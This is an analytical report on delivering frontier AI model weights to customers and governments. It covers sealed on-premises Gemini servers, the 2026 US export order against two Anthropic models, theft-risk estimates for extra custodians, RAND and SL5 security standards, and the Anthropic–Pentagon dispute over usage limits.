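On 22 April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, began previewing an appliance that runs Gemini on a single server, built by Dell with eight Nvidia chips. General sale was expected in June or July, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that customers get "the actual model" and that "Google doesn't own this hardware". The appliance is sealed and built to lose the weights when the power goes off.

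Cirrascale's product differs less from Google's own on-premises product than VentureBeat suggested. VentureBeat presented it as a break because the weights sit entirely outside Google's infrastructure, but Google's connected version already ran on hardware that customers owned, and Cirrascale (2026) describes its product as Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. The company also says customers run the model on "their own infrastructure in Cirrascale data centers", so some of these "on-premises" copies will be in Cirrascale's buildings.

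A third company can now own and house the machine, which adds a custodian. The minimum hardware has also shrunk to one server, whereas Driggers said that a private installation from Google itself needed a "gigantic footprint". A mid-sized bank or a small country's health ministry could afford one server. Driggers mentioned businesses in countries that forbid data to leave and have no Google data centre.

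He sells the product, so he may overstate demand. He said that financial firms headed the list of interested buyers, followed by drug research, medical data and the public sector. He also predicted that "major banks will finally do stuff like this" towards the end of 2026, which implies that few of them had done so by April, a year after Google's announcement.

### What OpenAI offers companies

OpenAI's customers can cite the Los Alamos precedent most directly, because OpenAI set it. But the company's commercial offers have stopped well short of delivering a model.

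On 18 May 2026 OpenAI and Dell announced a partnership to bring Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to "hybrid and on-premises enterprise environments". The announcement does not mention moving weights, although its title suggests it and Dell's technology chief spoke of customers deploying AI "within their premises". Codex will connect with Dell's data platform, on which companies store their own code and documents (OpenAI, 2026). The two firms will also explore how Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and "other API-based solutions" could work with Dell's AI servers. An API lets one program send requests to another, in this case to a model on a remote server. So the Codex software moves closer to the customer's data, while the model apparently stays where it was.

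Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* explains that Dell had already arranged to sell servers that run Gemini itself, with one licence per server. OpenAI therefore had a hardware partner that knew how to install a closed model on a customer's premises, and a year's experience from Los Alamos. It still chose the hosted form for this deal. Either it did not want to sell weights to companies or too few companies insisted on having them. Both explanations count against the idea that one delivery soon leads the developer to sell the same package to everyone.

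OpenAI's standard contract terms, the *Service terms* (2026), are more ambiguous. The version updated on 13 November has a section on "Licensed Materials", which customers install on their own machines or private clouds. The definition covers software, containers and other modules, delivered as "source code, object code, data, and/or other works". Weights are data, so they could in principle be included, although the terms do not mention them.

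These conditions are poorly suited to model weights. Customers may use the materials only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them, may not modify them, and must delete every copy when the contract ends. An air-gapped model could not connect to OpenAI's services, though a lawyer could argue that the same section counts the materials as part of those services. A laboratory also could not retrain a model without modifying it. The terms are clearly meant for ordinary programs, such as the Codex software that programmers install. OpenAI would surely negotiate a separate contract before giving anyone a frontier model's weights, so the general terms are weak evidence of its intentions.

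VentureBeat also asked Driggers about on-premises deployments of OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure. Driggers, a competitor, called them "a lot different" and implied that they were cut-down versions. The article does not name the models, which could be OpenAI's open-weight ones.

OpenAI's partnerships with foreign governments are another way its weights could go abroad. One of the largest is Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an August paper on how far countries can free themselves from foreign AI, lists it among the flagships of the Emirates' AI programme. A data centre needs a copy of a model's weights to serve it, so if OpenAI's closed models run in Abu Dhabi, their weights are there too. That would still be hosting, much as Amazon hosts Claude, unless the Emirati state or a local company could read the weights.

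The Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on their cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the chips and much of the hardware expertise remain American. The Emirates wanted computing power and good relations with Washington, but the deal doesn't show whether they ever asked for a model's weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

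On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier, while only approved organisations could use Mythos 5, a more specialised model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, quotes the instruction to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

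The government reportedly acted because someone had found a jailbreak that exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the letter as requiring Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to a foreign person. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Companies that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. Some had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks.

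On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable returned to foreign users on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The interruption lasted less than three weeks.

Earlier US export controls covered items that cross a border. From 2022 they restricted advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. The June order was the first to use export controls to restrict access to a running model, and the legal powers behind it remain in place.

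For foreign governments, losing access had been a theoretical worry until this order. A hosted copy in a government's own country would not have helped, because Anthropic had to cut that off too. Weights on the government's own air-gapped machines would have kept working. In this respect, the order is a stronger reason to hold weights than anything that has happened at Los Alamos, where the custodian works for the same government that signs the export orders.

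But the order also makes it harder to get weights delivered abroad. Its licence requirement covers answering a foreigner's questions, so it certainly covers sending that foreigner the weights. An ally that wants a copy because it no longer trusts Washington needs Washington's permission to import one, and again for each new version. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have let the US government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. OpenAI or Google might be willing to supply a friendly defence ministry but unable to do so.

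Singapore's air-gapped deployment of Gemini only partly protects it from being cut off. The US government could order Google to stop supplying updates, and the existing machines would keep running only as long as they needed nothing from Google.

### How allies responded

As Woodward and Rogoyski report, President Emmanuel Macron of France said publicly that Europe's governments could not rely on AI that someone else could turn off from one day to the next. He and other European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit in Evian soon after the order. RUSI reports that the meeting was inconclusive and did not cover the order. Europeans had already felt left out when Anthropic first limited Mythos to a small group, and RUSI says the company widened that group in early June to try to make amends.

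A government that shares Macron's complaint could ask for a promise of continued access, buy a sealed appliance, ask for the weights or turn to models that no American company controls. Most of the public plans of 2026 take the last course. The European Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes support for European open-source tools and for the infrastructure behind frontier AI. In Britain, a group of companies including the defence contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

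Britain's choice is informative because it has its own nuclear weapons laboratories, and so a better claim to equal treatment than almost any other country. The choice suggests that British officials don't expect to get a copy of OpenAI's best model, which would be faster and cheaper than building one, though they may also be quietly seeking a copy. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British firms are building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts. A single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much, so the British model is unlikely to match the American leaders.

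The June order strengthened a demand that already existed. The European package and the British model were already about to be announced when Lutnick wrote the letter, and Chile's president had presented Latam-GPT, a regional model for Latin America, in February. Microsoft had seen the same anxiety in Europe a year earlier. After the US tariffs of April 2025, it promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services.

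### Advice to governments that depend on American models

Woodward and Rogoyski make the most developed public argument for keeping weights within a country's borders. They conclude that almost no country outside the United States and China can train frontier models at the pace of the leaders. The computing cluster alone costs three to five billion dollars, and the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They therefore recommend "inference sovereignty", running models on computers the country controls, whoever trained them. They estimate this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

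They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Organisations should store the model's weights locally and have enough chips to run them, because a government can close a download site as easily as a service. Security-critical operators should regularly practise switching over, so that a cut-off like June's would leave them with a weaker model instead of none.

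The paper recommends that allies hold weights, but mostly not those of closed American models. It mentions "open-weight or licensed models" as candidates for local computers. A licensed model could be a sealed copy of Gemini or, in theory, weights handed over unsealed, but the paper never develops the second possibility. It tells allies to ask Washington to promise published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access stops.

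Promises probably would not satisfy them, judging by the paper's example of GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the navigation system's civilian signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI would be even less credible, because private companies control the models and answer to shareholders as well as to their government.

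Europe could afford to build its own navigation system. If the paper is right that most countries can't do the same for frontier AI, they have fewer alternatives and will become more likely over time to request a closed model's weights. How likely depends on the open-weight models available to them. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its developer recommends running it on at least 64 chips. A country that finds that performance gap acceptable has little reason to ask OpenAI for weights, but one that wants the best model for cyber defence still has reason to ask.

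Woodward and Rogoyski argue that what happened in June could happen again, even though access returned within weeks. They say governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, and they point to a new process for government review of models before release. They admit that they are generalising from a single case, but even a modest chance of a repeat may justify a local fallback for a ministry planning a ten-year system.

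### Where Anthropic stands

Anthropic was the target of the order and has an interest in reassuring foreign customers. It warned in its prospectus that the US government's actions and attitudes could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Putting copies of its model weights on customers' machines would be one way to limit that damage, but the same government would have to license the exports.

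Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some room to accept or refuse requests for weights. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The directors could refuse a profitable delivery on safety grounds without neglecting their duty. They could also justify delivering weights to, for example, an allied cyber defence agency.

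Anthropic's actions in June are better evidence of its current practice. Within days, it switched off Fable and Mythos for all users, including those on other companies' clouds. It could not have done that if it had given ordinary customers copies that worked without it. This is not evidence about Claude Gov, whose deployed copies Anthropic cannot shut down, but it suggests that the company had offered commercial customers only hosted copies of its two best models.

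### Did Los Alamos set this off?

The dates from the two sides look like this:

| Date | Los Alamos and the US government | Other customers and offers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | OpenAI and Los Alamos announce their plan | |
| 9 April 2025 | | Google announces Gemini on customers' premises |
| May 2025 | The o3 weights reach Los Alamos, according to Vox | |
| 27 August 2025 | | Google releases air-gapped Gemini, with Singapore's agencies, KDDI and Liquid C2 as early users |
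| 28 August 2025 | Los Alamos announces that Venado is running o3 | |
| 22 April 2026 | | Cirrascale offers Gemini on one server; Google quotes Samsung SDS as a user |
| 18 May 2026 | | OpenAI and Dell announce the Codex partnership |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdraws both models worldwide |
| 1 July 2026 | | Fable 5 returns to foreign users |

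The delivery is very unlikely to have prompted Google's product, which Google announced a month before the weights arrived and released one day before Los Alamos revealed that o3 was running. Google could have been reacting to the January plan, but it would have had only ten weeks to form a partnership with Nvidia, adapt Gemini to Nvidia's chips and line up customers. HTX's chief AI officer is quoted in the April announcement as looking forward to using Google's local cloud and search tools, though the quotation does not mention Gemini. Singapore's interest in keeping AI on its own premises was probably well established by then.

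The June order is a more immediate cause of later demand than the Los Alamos delivery. Macron's warning directly followed the order, and Woodward and Rogoyski based their argument on it without mentioning Los Alamos. The demand behind Cirrascale's appliance and the Samsung SDS installation is harder to date, because a customer may have been negotiating for months before an announcement. Samsung SDS could in principle have heard about Venado first, but it had its own reasons, which would have applied even if OpenAI had never worked with a weapons laboratory.

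The buyers' explanations also suggest, though only weakly, that Los Alamos did not influence them. Goh wanted data to stay in Singapore, Lee wanted fast replies in the factory, and Driggers spoke of trust, security and steady performance. None of them cited Los Alamos in these statements, but a press release would be unlikely to mention a rival's nuclear contract anyway.

The form in which the models were supplied is stronger evidence that buyers weren't copying Los Alamos. Los Alamos probably received readable files, whereas every named buyer of a closed model got one sealed inside Google's software. But what those buyers first asked for is not public, and Google had designed the sealed version before it named any customers for it. The form therefore probably reflects what Google was willing to sell as much as what buyers wanted.

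If later customers cite a precedent, Google's appliance will serve them better than OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos, whose terms are secret. A bank that wants Claude or GPT on its premises can point to a Gemini server that Dell will sell it. Driggers expects other frontier developers to follow Google with similar products, and VentureBeat thought Google acted because it would otherwise lose regulated customers to open models or Microsoft.

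## How much does each extra custodian add to the risk of theft?

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so every organisation that receives one gives thieves another chance. The added risk depends mostly on how well the new custodian guards its copy, and a little on how many copies already exist. A nuclear weapons laboratory probably adds little. If the developer was the sole custodian before, a customer that protects the weights only as well as the developer does could nearly double the risk.

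### A simple formula

Suppose each custodian has the same chance, p, of losing the weights in any one year, and that what happens at one site doesn't affect the others. Each custodian keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − p, so all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one loss is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Nobody knows the true value of p, the chance that a custodian loses the weights in a given year, so this example assumes 2%. The chance that at least one custodian loses them in a year is then 9.6% with five custodians and 33% with twenty. Keeping the weights for longer adds risk in the same way as adding custodians. Five custodians that keep a copy for three years run the same risk as fifteen that keep one for a year, about 26%.

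A careless custodian adds much more risk than a careful one. If a sixth organisation with a 10% chance of a loss joins the five, the total risk rises from 9.6% to 18.6%, so the sixth adds almost as much risk as the other five combined.

A new custodian changes whether the weights are stolen only if everyone else would have kept them safe, so it adds its own p multiplied by the chance that no existing copy is stolen that year. At 2%, a second custodian adds almost two percentage points, but a twenty-first adds only 1.3. A developer whose model already sits in many places can fairly argue that one more delivery adds less risk than the first did. But it could say the same about the twenty-second customer and every one after that, even though each delivery raises the total risk.

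### Counting the copies that already exist

A model's weights exist in many copies even if no customer has received them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model runs, explains that companies have to serve their users from rented chips, shared data centres and sites in many regions. The copies at those sites stay the same through millions of requests.

It is better to count the organisations that run their own security than to count each of these copies as a separate custodian, because fifty data centres with the same security team, software and access rules don't have fifty independent chances to fail. For Claude, that means at least three custodians: Anthropic, Amazon and Google. If OpenAI and Microsoft were the only custodians of o3 in May 2025, Los Alamos became the third. If each had an independent 2% chance of theft per year, the total yearly risk rose from 4.0%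 to 5.9%.

Sealed appliances could greatly increase the number of custodians, since Cirrascale's version of Gemini needs only one server. Each appliance should be far safer than a plain delivery if its seal holds. But if 300 banks and ministries each had a 0.1% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 26%, the same as for fifteen ordinary custodians at 2% each.

### Where the formula misleads

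Custodians' risks aren't fully independent, because they buy chips and software from the same few suppliers, and one flaw can expose many of them at once. If each custodian's chance of a loss stays at 2%, shared flaws make it less likely that anyone loses the weights in a given year, because the losses are concentrated in a few bad years. In the extreme case, where all twenty custodians fail together or not at all, the yearly chance of a loss is 2%, compared with 33% if they were independent. But a bad year is much worse, since a flaw in the seal of an appliance, for example, could affect all 300 machines.

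The formula also treats theft like a fire, which breaks out at random. A thief looks for the easiest site. Suppose that one group makes a single serious attempt each year and knows which custodian is weakest. Twenty equally careful custodians are then no riskier than one, but a single careless one makes a great difference:

| Custodians | Chance of a loss if losses are independent | Chance of a loss if one attacker picks the weakest site |
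|---|---|---|
| One at 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Five at 2% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Twenty at 2% | 33% | 2% |
| Five at 2% and one at 10% | 18.6% | 10% |

Real attackers probably fall somewhere between these two assumptions. An intelligence service can try several sites in the same year, which brings the risk back towards the middle column, and it may misjudge which site is weakest. On either assumption, a developer should worry more about its least secure custodian than about how many custodians it has.

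The known incidents fit this. Meta's LLaMA and the Mistral model both leaked after the companies gave outsiders the files. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of security at AI companies, describes a case from April 2026 in which a contractor's access let unauthorised people use Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's model. This is much less serious than taking the model's weights, but they too got in through another organisation.

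Experience is of little help in estimating p. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Suppose that by then custodians had held frontier weights for a combined 30 years, for instance ten custodians for three years each. The chance of no theft in that time would be 55% if p were 2%, 21% if it were 5% and 4% if it were 10%. A clean record of that length would therefore be good evidence against 10%, but would barely help distinguish 2% from 5%. A state that had stolen weights would also have every reason to keep the theft secret.

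Finally, the formula gives the chance of a first theft and leaves out the damage. If the first thief posts the files online, a second theft changes nothing. But if the first thief is a state that keeps them secret, a second theft by a criminal group creates a new danger, so the 1.3 points understate the risk that the twenty-first custodian adds.

The damage from each theft may be shrinking. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what happens if developers stop spending more on training and instead improve their models by using more computing power for each answer. A thief would then save only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold a year for a model of a given standard, and would still have to pay for the computing power to run the model. This argument applies best to a thief who wants to compete with the developer for millions of users. A government that wants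 help with a few hundred cyber operations needs far fewer answers and probably has the chips to produce them.

### RAND's case for few copies

Much of the worry about the number of copies comes from RAND's 2024 report. Even at SL2, the second-lowest of its security levels, RAND considered it critical to gather all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, because many other protections depend on it. For example, a company can't log who opens a file it doesn't know exists. At SL3, the weights should be in "a small number of centrally managed locations". A company may keep separate copies for training, research and serving customers, but its researchers may not simply make another. RAND warned that a thief can still get the weights from a less secure copy, however well the others are protected.

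That advice doesn't ban deliveries, since RAND's list of five environments where AI models need protection includes "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model independently. But simply handing over the weights fits the advice badly. Central management is difficult when the customer manages its own copy, and the SL3 benchmark also bars even authorised users from reading any copy directly. They have to work through software that makes copying hard.

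The administrators at Los Alamos can probably open the weight files. Unless the laboratory has installed such software to stop them, its copy doesn't meet this part of SL3, despite the guards and the air gap. One missing measure doesn't prove that a site is insecure, and RAND offered its benchmarks as rough guides. But this measure is one of the main defences against insiders, and an air gap does much less to stop someone who already works in the building.

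The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. If the stricter group is right, even a few deliveries would be too many, because each customer needs its own administrators.

### What the SL5 draft would require of a customer

In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, with help from security staff at AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), calls for defences against an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

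Under the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a larger air-gapped network. Each enclave must fit within one facility. An organisation may have several enclaves but may not network them directly. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that getting the weights out would take impractically long. Larger transfers must use encrypted storage media.

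Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run programs there interactively. Two people must approve operations on the weights. The rooms follow American standards for places that hold the most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking entrance doors and no wireless devices. At least two specially vetted people must be present at all times.

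A customer's site could in principle be one of these enclaves. The weights of o3 were carried to Los Alamos in locked briefcases, which is the kind of transfer the draft calls for, provided OpenAI had encrypted them. Venado, the laboratory's machine that runs o3, fits the rules less well, because scientists also use it for weapons simulations and an enclave may contain only the software that the model needs. The laboratory would have to isolate part of the machine. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia could still send questions, because text uses little of the permitted data rate, but only from rooms built to the same standard.

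A bank could pay for such a room but would have more trouble vetting the people who work in it. Thiergart and colleagues designed five tiers of vetting to come as close to security clearances as a private company can, and they aren't sure that even the leading developers can vet people well enough without the government's help.

The draft also addresses some shared flaws. It requires an encrypted link between two facilities to use two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a fault in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. A developer could similarly vary the equipment it gives customers, although every extra design costs money to test and maintain.

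These rules are a preliminary, nonbinding draft, and they cover only models that a developer has decided need SL5. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would have little commercial reason to deliver the weights to anyone, but a government might still ask for them. The draft is therefore more useful for judging such a future request than for judging the delivery of o3, which is very unlikely to need SL5.

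### Monitoring how people use a model

Keeping weights in few places could also make international agreements about AI easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied how countries such as the United States and China could check whether the other side was keeping a promise about AI. Many promises, such as running a model only with certain safeguards, require someone to monitor every running copy. One approach they consider promising is to keep the weights inside a data centre with strong security and watch that data centre closely. Each delivery adds another building to watch, and the approach fails if a single copy is lost.

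Los Alamos is much better guarded than a bank, but it would be harder to check. Many of the technical methods for such checks aren't ready, so Scher and Thiergart rely heavily on access, including visits by foreign inspectors. A nuclear weapons laboratory is about the last place the United States would open to Chinese inspectors, while letting them into a bank's computer room would be a much smaller concession.

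The argument depends on an agreement that doesn't exist yet. It is also weaker for o3 than for the newest models, because once people can download open-weight models of similar ability, nobody can monitor all use of that ability, whatever happens to the copy on Venado.

### Is a weapons laboratory safer than the developer?

Supporters of the delivery can argue that Los Alamos guards secrets better than OpenAI does. The laboratory has no public rating on RAND's scale to test this, but recent evidence reflects poorly on the developers' security.

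On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, which is enough to stop criminal groups but not a skilled state, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) uses the same wording, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the two companies' practices, agreed that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

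Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reason to doubt the exact score, but Anthropic's own account of its security is similar. Faisal reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders, and governments that use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

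Anthropic had already narrowed its aims in May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, when it changed a footnote in its safety policy so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the whole industry needs the SL4 security that Anthropic now recommends, anything less from Anthropic is presumably not enough.

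The developers are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from US intelligence agencies. But they still have to defend systems that millions of people can reach. In September, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) described a break-in at ChatGPT as the latest in a series of breaches. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws before criminals do, and it doesn't show that anyone could have reached the weights.

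A government laboratory has advantages that a company can't easily buy. It can take its model off the internet, whereas a commercial service has to stay online, and RAND thought off-the-shelf products and standard methods couldn't feasibly defend a connected system against a determined, capable state. RAND's requirements for SL5 include protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence, which governments already know how to provide. Governments can also use classified reports about who is planning an attack. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, concluded from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts that AI companies face threats from states that no single company can handle alone. They want governments to share such reports with developers. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and so has an interest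 in more security spending, but their point about classified intelligence doesn't depend on that.

Clearances and air gaps sometimes fail. RAND's examples of spies with inside access include Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst who worked for Cuba, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked for Moscow. RAND also cites Stuxnet, malicious software that got into Iran's nuclear facilities. However, Stuxnet was a small program that had to get in, while a thief at Los Alamos would have to get very large files out.

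A copy on the laboratory's classified network is probably safer from foreign states than OpenAI's own copies are. This is less certain for the first months after the delivery, when Venado may not yet have joined that network.

But even a safer laboratory added to the total risk, because OpenAI presumably kept its own copies of o3. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the developer has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a year and the laboratory has a 0.5% chance. The chance that at least one of them loses the weights is then about 5.5%. A delivery could lower the total risk only if the developer deleted its own copies, which it won't do with a model it sells.

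An extra half a percentage point of risk may be acceptable for a model that helps to look after nuclear weapons, and a thief who wants the easiest target would still choose the developer. If the weights went instead to a bank that guards them exactly as well as the developer does, the total risk would rise to 9.8%. An allied weapons laboratory has its own guards and clearances, so its added risk would probably be much closer to Los Alamos's than to the bank's. The risk of theft is therefore a weak reason to refuse such an ally but a good reason to refuse the bank, unless the bank will accept a sealed copy.

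## Does delivery weaken the developer's bargaining position?

A developer that delivers weights may never have them stolen, but it can no longer cut the customer off once the files arrive. It can still refuse to supply the next model, which matters more as the delivered model becomes outdated. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best available test of how much leverage these powers give a developer. Anthropic could not switch off its deployed models, even though a cloud company probably held most of the copies. Just over six months after the break, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other developers' models.

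### What a threat to withdraw is worth

Suppose a model is worth 100 a year to a ministry that has no substitute. If the developer withdraws a hosted copy, the ministry loses all 100. The developer can therefore insist on a usage restriction that reduces the model's value to the ministry by 20 a year, because the ministry would lose more by refusing. If the ministry holds its own copy, it loses nothing at first when the developer ends the arrangement, so it can refuse the restriction.

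Most customers do have a substitute, such as a rival's closed model or an open-weight one. Suppose the best substitute is worth 90 a year and takes six months to install. Suppose also that models improve, so that in the second year the developer's newest version would be worth 150 and the rival's 135, while an old copy is still worth 100. The ministry's losses after a break then look like this:

| Arrangement | Loss in the first year | Loss in the second year |
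|---|---|---|
| Hosted copy, no rival | 100 | 150 |
| Hosted copy, sudden cut-off, rival ready after six months | 55 | 15 |
| Hosted copy, developer keeps serving until the rival is ready | 5 | 15 |
| Own copy, no rival | 0 | 50 |
| Own copy, rival ready after six months | 0 | 15 |

If a rival is available, the ministry loses 70 over two years from a sudden cut-off. It would lose only 40 by accepting the restriction, so over that period the developer can still insist on it. But if the developer keeps the service running during the switch, the ministry loses only 20, hardly more than the 15 it would lose with its own copy. Six months' notice therefore protects a customer with good alternatives almost as well as having the weights. Having them matters far more to a customer with no alternative, because it would reduce that customer's second-year loss from 150 to 50.

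The developer also loses the customer's payments when it walks away. A government can hurt a developer in ways unrelated to the model, but this example leaves those out.

### How quickly a delivered copy ages

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compares models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, if a model has a time horizon of one hour when it is delivered, the best new models a year later would have time horizons of about ten hours.

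The o3 weights reached Los Alamos in May 2025. At METR's rate, five doublings would occur in the eighteen months to November 2026, a 32-fold increase. The true gap may be smaller, because METR's estimate describes recent progress and models may have improved more slowly in 2025.

A model with ten times the time horizon is not worth ten times as much to every customer. METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. A ministry that uses its copy to summarise old reports would lose little by keeping it for years, but one that uses it to find flaws in its own networks could lose most of the value within months, because attackers would have newer models. The customer can improve an old copy somewhat by retraining it or giving it better tools, but would struggle to make up a tenfold difference.

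The developer's bargaining position is weakest just after a delivery and recovers as the delivered model becomes outdated. How far it recovers depends on whether the customer can get an equally good new model elsewhere. Emil Michael of the Pentagon told reporters in September 2026 that the department had been wrong to rely on one model, partly because any single model might fall behind. Vincent quotes him as saying that the leading developer changes every month, "maybe every week".

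The developer can also withhold support. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while its competitors had been slower to send engineers to work alongside large customers. A customer that relies on one company's engineers for its daily work will be slow to replace them, even if it holds the weights.

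### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

The Pentagon used Claude under a special version of Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 this version allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a danger. While they were in force, its security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

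In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that frontier models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

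Two incidents made Pentagon officials worry about control as well as contract terms. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denies ever wanting a role in approving operations. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's main filing in the federal appeals court in Washington, adds that Amodei knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed an operation.

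Then, in January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Ma reports that Anthropic asked Palantir, whose military software used Claude, whether the model had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael took it as a warning that a guardrail or a refusal might stop the software in the next fight, and he told Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had no alternative supplier.

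No other frontier model had yet been cleared for classified work, so the Pentagon was in the same position as the ministry with a hosted copy and no rival model to turn to. Officials could have responded by demanding the weights, but they publicly demanded unrestricted use and more suppliers.

### The threats of February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its services without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

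Hegseth threatened to compel supply. Amodei disclosed the threat two days later and pointed out that it contradicted a second one, since the first treated Claude as essential to national security and the second treated Anthropic as a danger to it. The threat to compel supply concerned the terms of use, and neither Amodei's statement nor the California court's account of the meeting mentions an order to hand over weights.

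The government chose the designation instead. If the Pentagon had already held readable weights, it could have retrained the current model without compelling anyone. But it would still have needed Anthropic's cooperation, or a way to force it, to get the next model.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

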